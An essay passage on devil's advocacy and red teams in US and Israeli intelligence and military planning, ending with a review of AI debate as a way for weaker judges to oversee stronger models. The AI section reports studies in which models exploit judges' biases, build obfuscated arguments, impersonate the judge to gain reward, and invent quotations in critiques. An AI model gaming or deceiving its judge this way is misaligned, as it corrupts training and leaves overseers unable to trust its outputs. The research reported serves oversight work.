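In February 1975 Colby received a compromise proposal under which a senior officer would act as devil's advocate only on papers that were unusually important, clearly controversial or likely to do serious harm if wrong. Marchio found no record that Colby acted on it. The study had already observed that managers were most willing to accept the forms of challenge least likely to have a real effect.

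Only a much larger failure overcame this resistance. On 13 September 2001, two days after the attacks on New York and Washington, George Tenet, the Director of Central Intelligence, had a "Red Cell" set up inside the CIA. According to an account quoted on the blog Isegoria, he told its founders to tell him things that others did not and to make senior officials uncomfortable. The cell's papers were meant to provoke thought and did not carry the authority of an official estimate. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Red Team* recommends two of them, both from 2010, to students as models. One is about what would happen if foreigners came to see the United States as an exporter of terrorism, and the other is about why it was risky to count on European apathy about the war in Afghanistan.

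The Red Cell could choose an unusual question and did not have to oppose each estimate. This made its work less predictable than a devil's advocate's, but a false consensus could survive if the cell was writing about something else.

Congress went further in the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004, which followed the September 2001 attacks and the false estimates of Iraq's weapons. The act created a Director of National Intelligence, whose duties include alternative analysis, "commonly referred to as 'red team analysis'". A 2007 directive on analytic standards instructed analysts to include alternatives in their own work where appropriate. Dissent became partly the job of a separate office and partly a duty of every analyst. Making it every analyst's duty covers far more papers, but analysts must then look for weaknesses in arguments they have just made.

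### Role-played and sincere dissent

The managers who complained about role-play in 1974 had no experiments to cite, but psychologists and management researchers have since tested the point. David Schweiger, William Sandberg and James Ragan (1986), in *Group Approaches for Improving Strategic Decision Making*, had small groups of MBA students recommend a strategy for a company in one of three ways:

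- **Devil's advocacy.** Half the group proposed a plan and the other half criticised it, without offering an alternative, until both halves could accept a revised version.
- **Dialectical inquiry.** Half the group proposed a plan, and the other half built a rival plan on opposite assumptions. They then debated until they agreed.
- **Consensus.** The whole group discussed the case freely and looked for a solution that everyone could accept.

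Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry both produced better recommendations and brought out better assumptions than consensus, with dialectical inquiry doing best on assumptions. But members of these groups were less satisfied than members of the consensus groups, accepted their group's decision less readily and were less willing to keep working together. These problems matter little in a single experiment, but a standing office has to deal with them every week.

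Charles Schwenk statistically combined the results of earlier experiments in a 1990 meta-analysis. He found that people made better decisions when a devil's advocate had criticised an expert's recommendation than when they received the recommendation alone. The evidence for dialectical inquiry was less clear.

These experiments compared assigned dissent with little or no dissent. In *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (2001), Charlan Nemeth, Keith Brown and John Rogers compared assigned dissent with sincere dissent. Some groups had a member who sincerely held a minority view, and others had a devil's advocate who argued for the same view. The researchers varied what the group knew of the devil's advocate's own opinion. The sincere dissenter prompted more and better solutions than any devil's advocate, even one the group knew to believe the assigned position. In a related experiment,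 Nemeth and other colleagues found that a devil's advocate could lead people to think of more arguments for what they already believed.

In *Productive Conflict in Group Decision Making* (2002), Stefan Schulz-Hardt, Marc Jochims and Dieter Frey found that real disagreement reduced groups' preference for further information supporting their existing choice more than devil's advocacy did, largely because groups that disagreed were less confident. They asked 201 employees and managers for their individual preferences, then put them in groups of three. In some groups all three members agreed, and in others one member disagreed with the other two. Some groups of each kind were told to use devil's advocacy.

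Listeners have good reason to discount an assigned objection. When an adviser objects unprompted, the listener learns that someone who has seen the evidence finds the official view unconvincing. A devil's advocate would have objected whatever the evidence showed, so the listener can learn only from the argument itself. A leader who cannot follow a technical argument therefore loses one of the few signs available, the adviser's conviction. The leader may also feel reassured that someone has considered the other side, even if nobody took it seriously.

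Defenders of assigned dissent reply that sincere dissenters often stay silent. A dissenter in a laboratory experiment risks only brief awkwardness with strangers, but a major who disagrees with a general's plan risks much more and has to keep working with everyone else who wrote it. Micah Zenko, who wrote a book on red teams, said at a Council on Foreign Relations event that headquarters staff work together for 16 to 20 hours a day, focused on the mission. He thought it unrealistic to expect them to challenge everyone around them. Assigning someone to dissent guarantees that somebody will object, and it protects the critic because colleagues can treat the objection as part of the job.

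Both arguments are sound, and they suggest that a leader should look for advisers who already disagree before assigning anyone to dissent. The leader should bring these advisers in, as Schulz-Hardt and colleagues did when they put together their mixed groups, and protect them. Assigned dissent is most useful when everyone agrees or nobody dares to disagree, but that is also when a group is most likely to dismiss the critic as playing a part.

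### The compound in Abbottabad

A red team can avoid some of this artificiality if its members look at the evidence afresh and say what they believe. American officials used such a team in April 2011, when President Barack Obama was deciding whether to attack a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. The CIA had traced a courier for Osama bin Laden to the compound the previous summer. It had high walls and no telephone or internet connection, the residents burned their rubbish, and a tall man sometimes walked in the courtyard. Nobody had a photograph of the man's face or a source who had seen bin Laden there.

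The journalists Mark Bowden, in *The Finish* (2012), and Peter Bergen, in *Manhunt* (2012), reconstructed the deliberations over whether Osama bin Laden was in the Abbottabad compound. The CIA officer who led the analysis was about 95% sure that he was. Bowden reports that most estimates were around 80%. Michael Morell, the CIA's deputy director, said 60%. He told the president that the circumstantial case for Iraq's weapons of mass destruction, which had been wrong, was stronger than this one.

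Michael Leiter, who ran the National Counterterrorism Center, wanted analysts who had not worked on the case to review it. He warned that if the raid failed, investigators would later ask why nobody had done so. The reviewers considered who else might live in the compound and found no better explanation than bin Laden. They were still less confident than the CIA's team that he was there, and their lowest estimate was 40%. When Leiter presented their findings in the last days before the decision, he added that even 40% was far better than anything the government had had in ten years.

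Morell attributed the disagreement to experience, not to secret evidence that only one side had seen. The counterterrorism analysts had recently had a run of successes and trusted their judgment, while those who had lived through the failure over Iraq trusted theirs less. The numbers Obama received therefore reflected his advisers' past experience as well as the evidence about the compound.

Obama treated the odds as fifty-fifty and told his advisers that he could not base the decision on any greater certainty. He later complained to Bowden that the probabilities had disguised uncertainty instead of giving him more useful information. He ordered the raid on 29 April, and American forces found and killed bin Laden.

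Jeffrey Friedman and Richard Zeckhauser (2015), in *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability*, criticised this way of handling the estimates. Disagreement between experts is not a reason to default to 50%. The simple average of 95%, 80%, 60% and 40% is about 69%. A president might give more weight to the people who knew the case best, or to those who had no stake in it, but would need an unusual set of weights to end up at 50%.

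Whether the difference mattered depended on what Obama stood to gain or lose. If raiding an innocent household would have been as bad as finding bin Laden would have been good, the raid was worthwhile only if the chance that he was there exceeded 50%, so it mattered whether that chance was 50% or 69%. If a mistaken raid would have been half as bad, the threshold was 33%, and even the most sceptical reviewer's estimate was high enough to justify going ahead. In that case the red team helped by showing that the president could act without settling the experts' disagreement.

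A teaching guide from the Council on Foreign Relations cites the CIA Red Cell's alternative analyses before the bin Laden raid as an example of successful red teaming. The raid's result does not show this by itself, because bin Laden's presence favours the confident officer over the sceptics. An estimate of 95% scores 0.0025 on the Brier scale and an estimate of 40% scores 0.36, where lower is better. But this is only one event, and the sceptics may still have been right about how strong the evidence was. A better reason to call the review a success is that it reached the president, with its reasons, while he could still change his mind.

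### Red teams in military planning

Armed forces adopted red teams for similar reasons. After the invasion of Iraq, American commanders saw that their plans had overestimated the Iraqi security forces and underestimated the chance of sectarian violence. In 2004 the Army founded a school at Fort Leavenworth, Kansas, called the University of Foreign Military and Cultural Studies. It taught officers to recognise biases in their own thinking and to test the assumptions in a plan. Many of the combatant commands, the headquarters that run American operations around the world, set up red teams within a decade. Central Command, which covers the Middle East, started its red team in April 2006 on the orders of Donald Rumsfeld, the defence secretary, according to a magazine article quoted on the website Red Teams.

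*Who Stress-Tests U.S. War Plans?* (Gerber, 2026) distinguishes red teaming from war games, which military staffs often confuse with it. A war game tests how a plan holds up against an enemy's possible moves, while a red team in Gerber's sense checks whether the plan's assumptions are true. A plan that depends on an allied army can do well in a war game even if that army would not fight, because the players assume it will.

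The school lost its funding in October 2021. *Maximize Your Returns* (Oren, 2026) cites a *Forbes* report that the Army moved the school's $2.5 million to other priorities. No successor took over, and red-team education survived only in scattered courses and online modules. Because $2.5 million is tiny for the American military, the closure mainly shows how little the Army's leaders valued the school. Gerber attributes the wider decline of red teams to shortages of time and resources and to resistance from people who disliked being challenged.

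Some people who knew the training thought it had become too slow. A graduate who blogs as logos52, in *On Red Team's Closure*, calls the closure fully justified and would have kept about a fifth of the programme. The blogger argues that the methods required facilitators and long workshops that busy leaders don't have time for, and that language models can now produce objections in minutes. This is one graduate's opinion, not the Army's explanation, but Gerber heard a similar worry from planners. She replies that a false assumption discovered during an operation takes much longer to correct.

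Oren tried to measure how much of the practice remains. The Army's main planning manual mentions red teaming 10 times in more than 400 pages, while the Marine Corps equivalent mentions it 61 times. The Air Force's manual on operations has two paragraphs on red teams and describes them as playing the enemy. In September 2024 an Army database listed 235 red-team positions across the active Army, the National Guard and the Reserve. Counting words in manuals is a crude method, and high numbers do not guarantee acceptance. General James Amos faced persistent resistance to red teaming while commandant of the Marine Corps, according to a War on the Rocks review of Zenko's book.

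Gerber and Oren disagree about how widely to revive red teaming. Oren wants trained people at every level down to the battalion, working alongside the planners from the start, usually as an extra duty. Gerber would give all planners some training but keep permanent teams mainly for commands that constantly revise plans for major wars, while other commands could bring in outside reviewers. Oren's proposal would catch mistakes earlier, but people who help write a plan are less likely to question it, especially if the commander responsible for the plan also writes their performance reports.

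Neither Oren nor Gerber can show how much red teams improve plans. Oren relies partly on a retired general's recollection of the 1989 invasion of Panama, and on the deception that preceded the Normandy landings, decades before the Army taught red teaming. Both operations succeeded, but nobody knows how they would have gone without the analysis Oren credits. Gerber asks the Pentagon to study which arrangements work and under what conditions, which it could reasonably have done before closing the school.

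Her own experience is better evidence of how red teams fail. She served on Central Command's team in 2012 and 2013, when its planners assumed that Afghan forces could hold off the Taliban after the international mission ended, and that the Syrian president, Bashar al-Assad, would soon fall. The red team questioned both assumptions. The Taliban took Kabul in 2021, and Assad stayed in power until the end of 2024. She chose these two examples herself, so they do not show how often the team was right. In both cases, the planners acknowledged the team's alternatives but left them out of the formal plans. They had no order to prepare for them, no incentive to complicate their work and no obligation to tell the commander about them.

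### Why objections go nowhere

The procedure did not require the planners at Central Command to respond to the red team. A team in this position can easily become a token that lets leaders say someone has tested the plan, whether or not they read the results. Gerber quotes a 2024 study by the research institute Data & Society, which found that organisations often "enroll red teaming for optics".

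Capture by the host organisation is harder to see, because a captured red team may still be busy and well liked. In the Israeli history reviewed for INSS, the unit's effectiveness closely followed how much Aman's chief trusted its head. Some trust is necessary, since a chief will not listen to a critic whose judgement he does not respect. But a critic can also earn trust by raising only objections the chief finds acceptable, and a critic who loses that trust may lose the staff and access needed to do the job. Moving the unit to another organisation would make it more independent, but its members would hear less about what the analysts were doing.

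Critics also need access to the evidence and to someone with the power to act. The six or seven members of an American aviation red team formed in 1995 consistently got weapons and explosives past airport screeners, Zenko told the Council on Foreign Relations. They reported this to the Federal Aviation Administration, which did little to make the airlines improve.

Some of the officials consulted in 1974 wanted the devil's advocate to work before anyone had written a draft, and others thought the criticism would be more useful afterwards. A critic who starts early has less to criticize, but one who starts late faces authors who have already defended their conclusions to their superiors. Even a correct objection may be useless if leaders have already acted on those conclusions.

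All of these problems are relevant to the Hamas attack on Israel of 7 October 2023, by which time the review unit had shrunk. *Political Priorities, Poor Intelligence Tradecraft, and the Suppression of Dissenting Views* (Hanauer and Connell, 2024) describes the unit as one civilian and a few reservists. All Israel News' *IDF implements radical changes in its intelligence branch after Oct 7 failures*, citing Israel's Army Radio, describes it as two officers authorized to review only the assessments of Aman's research division.

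Even so, its head challenged the prevailing view that Hamas wanted quiet in Gaza and could not mount a large attack. According to The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil's Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn*, he warned in notes of 21 and 26 September that Hamas would soon start a confrontation, because Israel and Saudi Arabia were moving towards normal relations and the rival Palestinian Authority was recovering. The notes went to all the senior decision makers in the army and the government. He repeated the argument at an intelligence conference on 26 September and to the head of military intelligence the next day.

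His argument, as he later described it, was about Hamas's motives, while others had evidence of its preparations. Aman had obtained a Hamas plan for a large invasion, known as Jericho Wall, and a sergeant in its signals intelligence unit had noticed that Hamas's training followed the plan. Soldiers watching the border reported that men were examining the fence more and more often. A senior officer called the sergeant's scenario imaginary, and a commander threatened one of the border observers with a court martial if she kept talking about it. With a larger staff and authority over the whole directorate, the devil's advocate unit might have combined his argument about motives with the evidence of preparations.

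These warnings also complicate the lesson of the experiments. The sergeant and the border observers were sincere dissenters with direct evidence, and their superiors dismissed them as readily as they ignored the official devil's advocate. Sincerity helps when people of similar rank discuss a problem, but it did little to help a junior soldier change a general's settled opinion.

If the leaders were used to the devil's advocate's objections, their response is easier to understand, though no easier to excuse. Suppose that 5 of every 100 official assessments are seriously wrong. If a devil's advocate objects to all 100, each assessment still has a 5% chance of being seriously wrong after the objection. If the critic instead objects to 4 of the 5 wrong assessments and 19 of the 95 correct ones, an assessment that draws an objection has a 4 in 23 chance of being wrong, or about 17%. This critic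 is very useful, but the official view is still right in most of the cases where the critic objects.

A leader should therefore take some precautions before being convinced of a threat. A 17% chance of a major attack is enough to justify a small precaution, such as sending more soldiers to the border for a few weeks or ordering a fresh look at the evidence. Lieutenant Colonel Meir Ohayon, whose battalion was among the first to respond on 7 October, said that one hour's warning would have let him put the local security squads on alert and block the roads.

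The army's chief of staff, Herzi Halevi, ordered a fresh look only on the morning of the attack. He was awake by 3:30 a.m. for a briefing on suspicious signs in Gaza, and he told Aman to review its information on the assumption that Hamas might want a war after all. Hanauer and Connell call this the first known request by a senior leader for an alternative analysis of Gaza. The head of the research division later said he had also drafted an urgent warning about Iran, Hezbollah and Hamas together. He had planned to send it after the religious holiday on which Hamas attacked.

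Aman has since enlarged the review unit, extended its authority to the whole directorate and raised its head's rank to brigadier general. These changes address the unit's lack of staff and access. But Hanauer and Connell doubt that the unit, however many resources it had, could have persuaded leaders so unwilling to question their view of Hamas.

Gerber proposes a remedy aimed at leaders. She would require planners to present a red team's findings to the commander and to give written reasons for setting any finding aside. American intelligence analysts have worked under a similar rule since 2015, when a revised directive required them to name their main assumptions, give credible alternatives and explain why they rejected them. In September 2023, such a rule would have required Israel's intelligence chiefs to explain in writing why they expected Hamas to keep the peace when they already had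 the Jericho Wall plan in their files. They might have written a confident answer and changed nothing, but somebody would have had to look for evidence to support it.

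## AI advisers arguing before a weaker judge

Unlike the governments that organized Project Solarium and Team B, AI researchers can run hundreds of contests between advisers and count how often the judge chooses correctly. The judge, like a minister, knows less than the advisers.

### How AI debate works

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, proposed AI debate in 2018 as a way to supervise AI systems whose work people cannot check directly. The basic procedure is as follows:

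1. A judge, who may be a person or a weaker AI, receives a question with two possible answers.
2. Two AI systems, often copies of the same model, each argue for one answer.
3. They reply to each other for a fixed number of rounds.
4. The judge reads the exchange and picks an answer.
5. In training, the winner earns a reward at the loser's expense, and the developer adjusts the models so that they win more often.

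A leader could get advice using only the first four steps, and most experiments have tested only those. The original proposal was about the fifth step, training. If honest arguments tend to win, training a model to win should also make it more honest.

*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) describes the central premise of debate as the idea that a true argument is easier to defend than a false one when an opponent is attacking it. A liar has to keep a whole story consistent, and the opponent only has to find one inconsistency.

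Debate can also shorten the judge's work. Suppose an adviser's conclusion rests on a calculation with 1,024 steps, one of which is wrong, and the judge has no time to check them all. The opponent says which half contains the mistake, then which half of that half, and so on. After ten rounds the two sides are arguing about a single step, which the judge can check.

Irving and his co-authors proved a general version of this. Guan and Hou (2026) explain in *When Debate Fails* that if the debaters play perfectly, a judge who can only do quick checks can settle any problem in a class called PSPACE. A computer can solve these problems with a reasonable amount of memory, though it may need an impossibly long time. But real debaters miss good arguments, and real judges make mistakes even on the last step, so the proof does not show how well debate works in practice.

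### The single consultant as a comparison

Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for one answer and the judge can question it. Julian Michael and colleagues introduced this comparison in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023). Their consultants were human, and many of the judges' mistakes happened because the consultant had obscured the relevant evidence. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that anyone deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in the same position as the judge in consultancy.

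In Michael's experiments, the debaters could read a story that the judge could not see, so an opponent could quote a passage that a lone consultant would have left out. In some later experiments, including those in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), the judge saw everything the debaters saw, and debate helped much less. Some of the early benefit therefore came from showing the judge hidden evidence, not from helping the judge weigh arguments. A minister would also benefit from seeing such evidence, because an AI adviser may have read thousands of reports that the minister will never open.

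One weakness of the comparison is that researchers usually assign the consultant the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always believes it will be right half the time. Nobody would employ such an adviser, and if a real one is right 90% of the time, a minister who always follows it will be too, so debate would have to beat 90%. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, therefore prefer "open consultancy", in which the AI works out its own answer and then argues for it. The older design is still useful for testing what happens when a persuasive adviser is wrong.

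### People as judges

Michael's judges had no strong opinions about the stories, but ministers usually have opinions about wars. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) chose a subject on which people had already taken sides. They recruited 68 people, half of whom accepted the scientific consensus on COVID-19 and half of whom were sceptical of it. The participants judged factual claims, such as whether homemade cloth masks filter out viruses less well than surgical ones. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, played the debaters and the consultants, with reference sources to cite. Each session lasted three rounds, and the judges could ask questions.

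The judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% over 448 debates but slipped from 61.4% to 60.0% over 448 consultancies. Consultants changed many judges' answers in both directions, so the average moved little. Judges who began with the wrong answer switched 75% of the time when the consultant argued for the right one, but judges who began with the right answer abandoned it about half the time when the consultant argued for the wrong one. Judges who accepted the scientific consensus abandoned the right answer even more often, in 60% of such cases, so sound general beliefs did not protect them from a persuasive adviser on a specific question. These judges went from right to wrong in 9% of debates, compared with 23% of consultancies.

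Rahman and colleagues also scored the judges' confidence on the Brier scale, where lower is better and answering "50%" to every question scores 0.25. The judges scored 0.231 after debates, slightly better than that baseline. After consultancies, in which they heard a single consultant, they scored 0.335, so they would have done better by answering "50%" every time.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger set of experiments with a stronger debater, Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers wrote 100 pairs of statements, each with one true and one false, about ten scientific and technological developments that few people know well. They chose judges so that about half began with a false general belief, for example that supersonic aircraft had never existed. A judge might decide whether American policy in the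 1970s had restricted an existing supersonic market or only supported exploratory research. Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words. Each person judged only one case, and the five experiments produced 507 human judgments.

| Arrangement | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| One judge, consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| One judge, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Majority vote of several judges after a debate | 43.1% | 62.5% |
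| Vote weighted by each judge's confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The improvement after debate is statistically significant, but 57.6% accuracy is far from reliable when guessing between two answers would be right 50% of the time. The published percentages imply that 92 people judged these debates, which gives a margin of error from about 47% to 67%, so the result is compatible with guessing.

The low starting point also makes the gain look larger. If the judges had ignored their prior beliefs and guessed at random, their accuracy would have risen from 41.3% to 50%. About half of the improvement could therefore have come from weakening false beliefs, without anyone recognising the better argument. That would still be useful, since a leader who stops being sure of a falsehood may ask for more evidence. The consultancy judges started at 51.3%, so they had less room for this kind of gain.

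Voting helped because some judges' mistakes cancelled out. Carro and colleagues calculated the votes from answers they had already collected. Letting the judges talk to one another added nothing, as groups were right 63.0% of the time after reading the debate and 62.2% after discussing it. Confidence was a better guide, since judgments rated at 85 or more out of 100 were right 75% of the time, but these made up only 28% of the total.

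These figures limit how much a lost debate should count against an adviser. Suppose an AI adviser is right 90% of the time, and a minister who hears it debate a rival picks the correct side 57.6% of the time, going by the arguments alone. If the minister sides with the rival, the chance that the original advice was right falls only from 90% to 87%. With the 65.3% accuracy of weighted voting, it falls to 83%, and with the 70.1% that Rahman and colleagues found, to 79%. A minister who followed the winner of every debate would therefore do much worse than one who always trusted the adviser. It would be better to treat a lost debate as a reason to investigate further, like the objections of a good devil's advocate.

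### When a critic helps an AI judge

The judge can also be an AI. Developers need AI judges because training a model takes far more judgments than people can supply. A government might also check a larger model with a smaller one that it trusts.

Elasky and colleagues tested a simpler arrangement than a full debate. One AI solved a problem and argued for its solution. A critic, another copy of the same model, then said whether it agreed and why. Nobody told the critic which side to take. A weaker model saw the problem, the solution and the argument, and judged whether the solution was correct. The problems were 976 programming tasks and 120 logic puzzles in which the solver must work out the rule that turns one grid into another.

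The researchers compared this with open consultancy for five pairs of models. They scored the judges by macro-F1, which averages how well a judge identifies correct solutions and how well it identifies wrong ones, so a judge that accepts everything scores badly. They also reviewed transcripts in which the judge reached the right verdict to see how often it had worked through the problem itself.

| Solver and critic | Judge | Task | Change in score with a critic | Judge did its own checking: consultancy, then with a critic |
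|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 points (+7.3 with a simpler prompt) | 99%, 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 points | 88%, 91% |
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 points | 100%, 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | No significant change | 82%, 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | No significant change | 67%, 53% |

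The critic helped in three of the five pairs. In those three, it was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from wrong ones, and the judge treated its objections as claims to check. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge did less checking of its own when it had a critic, summarising the critic's disagreement as if it were testimony.

Where the critic helped, it mainly reduced the share of wrong solutions that judges accepted, by 7 to 10 percentage points, without leading them to reject many more correct ones. On the programming tasks, a second consultant did not help as much as the critic, so the benefit did not come simply from using more computing power. Rebuttals did not measurably help. In 94 to 99% of cases, a judge that saw only the critic's opening statement reached the same verdict as one that saw the whole debate.

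Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, and the failures occurred in the pairs with less capable models, so general ability may explain part of the pattern. *When does debate help a weak judge*, a follow-up by the same researchers that added mathematics, describes a threshold of ability that a judge must reach before debate helps it.

Carro and colleagues also found mixed results when they replaced the human judges with AI models. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though this could be chance, and that of a small open model, Gemma-3-4B, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The larger models probably knew most of the facts already, so they could learn little from a debate, and it could still confuse them. The people knew much less, so they could learn more from it.

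### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

The example of the 1,024 steps assumed that the opponent knew where the mistake was. Beth Barnes described in 2020 what happens when the opponent doesn't know. A dishonest debater can make what researchers call an obfuscated argument, which breaks a false claim into many plausible parts and leaves the flaw in one that is easy to state but extremely hard to refute. The honest debater may be sure that the conclusion is wrong but unable to say which part is wrong. If the argument has 100 parts and the honest debater has to attack one at random, it will pick a sound part and lose 99 times out of 100.

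Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed a remedy in 2025 called prover-estimator debate. Guan and Hou describe how it works:

1. The prover makes a claim and breaks it into smaller claims.
2. The estimator gives each smaller claim a probability of being true.
3. The prover picks the one whose probability it thinks is most mistaken, and breaks it down in turn.
4. When a claim is simple enough, a trusted checker decides whether it is true. The prover gains if the estimator's probabilities were wrong.

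Unlike a challenger in an ordinary debate, the estimator can doubt the conclusion without being able to object to any particular part of the argument. For example, it can give each of 100 parts a 99% chance of being true, and if their errors are independent, the chance that all of them are true is only 37%.

The remedy is limited because small changes in the probabilities can greatly affect the conclusion. If an argument has 100 independent parts, raising each part's chance of being true from 99% to 99.9% raises the chance that all of them are true from 37% to 90%. The theory therefore guarantees success only for stable arguments, whose conclusions would survive slightly different probabilities for the parts. An honest prover has to find such an argument, and some true claims may not have one. The theory also assumes that the estimator's probabilities are accurate and that the simplest claims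 can be checked.

Guan and Hou tried to train models to play this game on questions about long texts, but the models did not learn it. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and the prover's behaviour hardly changed. Guan and Hou do not think this refutes the theory, because they argue that a good strategy can exist in theory without ordinary training methods finding it. Their evidence is limited because the models were so small that they often could not break a claim into relevant parts. They also did not plant hidden flaws, so the experiment did not test whether the method defeats obfuscated arguments.

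### Debaters that learn to exploit the judge

A debater earns its reward by convincing the judge, so training may teach it to exploit the judge's weaknesses. Liu and colleagues measured how exploitable people are. They generated debates about four detective stories, with one side accusing the real culprit and the other an innocent suspect. Without changing the facts of the story, they then rewrote one side's speeches to use a rhetorical trick: repeating an early framing of the case, slipping in logical fallacies, adding jargon or padding the argument. Each of 369 people judged one debate.

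The tricks moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards whichever side used them. Only 30% of the participants could tell which side had used them, and those who could were less likely to believe that side. The researchers kept only rewritten debates that had changed the verdict of at least one AI judge, so an average trick might have less effect. But they also told the models which tricks to use, and a model trained over thousands of debates might find better ones.

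Judges were also right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first, but only 41% when it spoke second. Speaking order may not have caused this difference, because the truthful side always spoke first in two stories and always second in the other two, and one pair of stories may have been easier.

AI judges also have weaknesses, and models quickly learn to exploit them. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained models on school mathematics problems, with an AI judge's approval as the reward and no opponent to point out errors. The judge's approval rate rose from 72% to 94%, while the share of correct answers stayed at 20%.

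Debate might prevent this by supplying one. Samuel Arnesen and colleagues trained both debaters and consultants in an early test, *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024). The consultants became repetitive, and most of the quotations in their second speeches had already appeared in their first.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger test at Google DeepMind. The researchers trained a model to solve competition mathematics problems, using a weaker model as the judge. In one version the judge saw only the solution. In the other, a critic first argued that the solution was wrong, and the same training improved the solver and the critic together. The researchers had the correct answers but used them only for measurement.

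Without a critic, the solver learned to insert text that impersonated the judge, and it was doing this about 90% of the time when training was 30% complete. The judge approved more and more solutions, but fewer of them were correct. With a critic, the judge stayed accurate for much longer. The solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when the researchers trained it directly on the correct answers. The two-point gain is small. The judge's longer-lasting accuracy is more useful, because developers who do not have the correct answers cannot tell when a model has started to deceive its judge, so they would not know when to stop training.

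The critic also learned to exploit the judge's preference for length. In early trials it wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time. Kenton and colleagues had to limit its objections to 150 words, which also left it less room to explain a subtle error. They think training by debate will normally end with the players fooling the judge unless developers impose restrictions like this one.

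This critic was closer to a devil's advocate than to the critic Elasky and colleagues used, because it was rewarded only when the judge rejected the solution. It often conceded early in training but rarely did so later, even with a version of its instructions that told it to confirm correct solutions. The reward thus produced the same drift to extremes that an intelligence manager had complained of in 1974.

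When the researchers weakened the judge further, the critic began to invent quotations and accuse the solver of mistakes it had not made. Letting the solver reply then helped the judge considerably. This may explain why rebuttals made no difference in the study by Elasky and colleagues. Their critics had not been through such training and erred mostly by approving wrong solutions, so there were few false accusations to rebut.

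Another possible defence is a jury, since a trick that works on one judge may fail on others with different weaknesses. The gains from voting among people support this idea, but the evidence for AI juries is weaker. When Carro and colleagues had three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 discuss a debate, a judge in the minority was more likely to give up a correct answer (26%) than a wrong one (18%). In panels of different models with different assigned personalities, a judge in the minority was less likely to give up a correct answer (19%) than a wrong one (26%). Panels of seven did no better than panels of three. In *SLMJury* (2026), a study of small AI judges, the best jury of three was right 89.61% of the time and the best single judge 89.55%, because the top judges made most of the same mistakes.

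None of these experiments trained debaters to win over a jury, so they do not show how long the protection would last. A debater that faced the same jury in every debate could learn the weaknesses its members share.

Better judging habits might also help. In the detective experiment, participants who said they had focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others who explained their choice. The first group may just have been more careful readers. Liu and colleagues suggest testing checklists that make judges assess the evidence, the logic and the replies to objections before they decide.

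### A growing gap in ability

A judge who can follow today's debaters may not be able to follow their successors. Joshua Engels and colleagues studied this in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), using four games in which a weaker AI supervises a stronger one. They rated the players' skill on chess's Elo scale. They found that debate had the highest success rate of the four games at a given gap in skill, but success fell in all of them as the supervised system became stronger.

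The results for debate were better in one respect. On a set of factual questions, smarter judges did better, while smarter debaters were no more successful than weaker ones. The debaters on both sides were equally strong, so their extra skill at persuasion seems to have cancelled out. The experiment assumed that both debaters would really try to win, but an opponent that shares the first debater's errors cannot always do so.

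Kenton and colleagues expect that developers could keep the gap small by using each generation of models to judge the next, so that no judge is far behind the system it supervises. Errors can build up along such a chain. If each of five steps independently works 90% of the time, all five work only 59% of the time. People are also at one end of the chain, and their ability does not improve with each new model.

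The human experiments are somewhat reassuring, because Carro's judges gained from debate even though they were presumably further behind the debaters than most of the AI judges were. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate may work best when the gap between judge and debaters is moderate. This explanation is tentative, since they did not vary the gap deliberately and people differ from AI judges in many other ways. Their questions were also simple apart from the unfamiliar facts, whereas a debate about a campaign plan would involve long chains of reasoning as well.

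### Mathematics needs no judge

In mathematics, people can sometimes rely on an AI's work without hearing anyone argue against it, because a program called a proof checker can confirm that every step of a proof follows from earlier steps and accepted axioms. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. AI agents found the proof and a computer checked it. Liu and colleagues mention the solution as an example of how far AI has come in mathematics.

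Debaters have to narrow a dispute down to one step because the judge cannot check them all. A proof checker does check every step, so it finds any hidden flaw, and long words or a confident tone do not affect the result. People still have to make sure that the statement proved is the one they wanted, but reading a statement is far easier than checking its proof. The Navier–Stokes proof, for example, shows that the equations can produce infinite speeds when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid, and a reader has to notice the condition about the force.

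A strategist could write an argument in the same formal language, and the program could confirm that the conclusion followed from the premises. That would rarely end the dispute, because strategists disagree mostly about the premises, as Eisenhower's teams did over whether time favoured the Soviet Union. Software cannot check what an adversary will do, but it can check whether a plan has enough fuel, ships and days, and it makes sense to settle such points that way before the debate begins.

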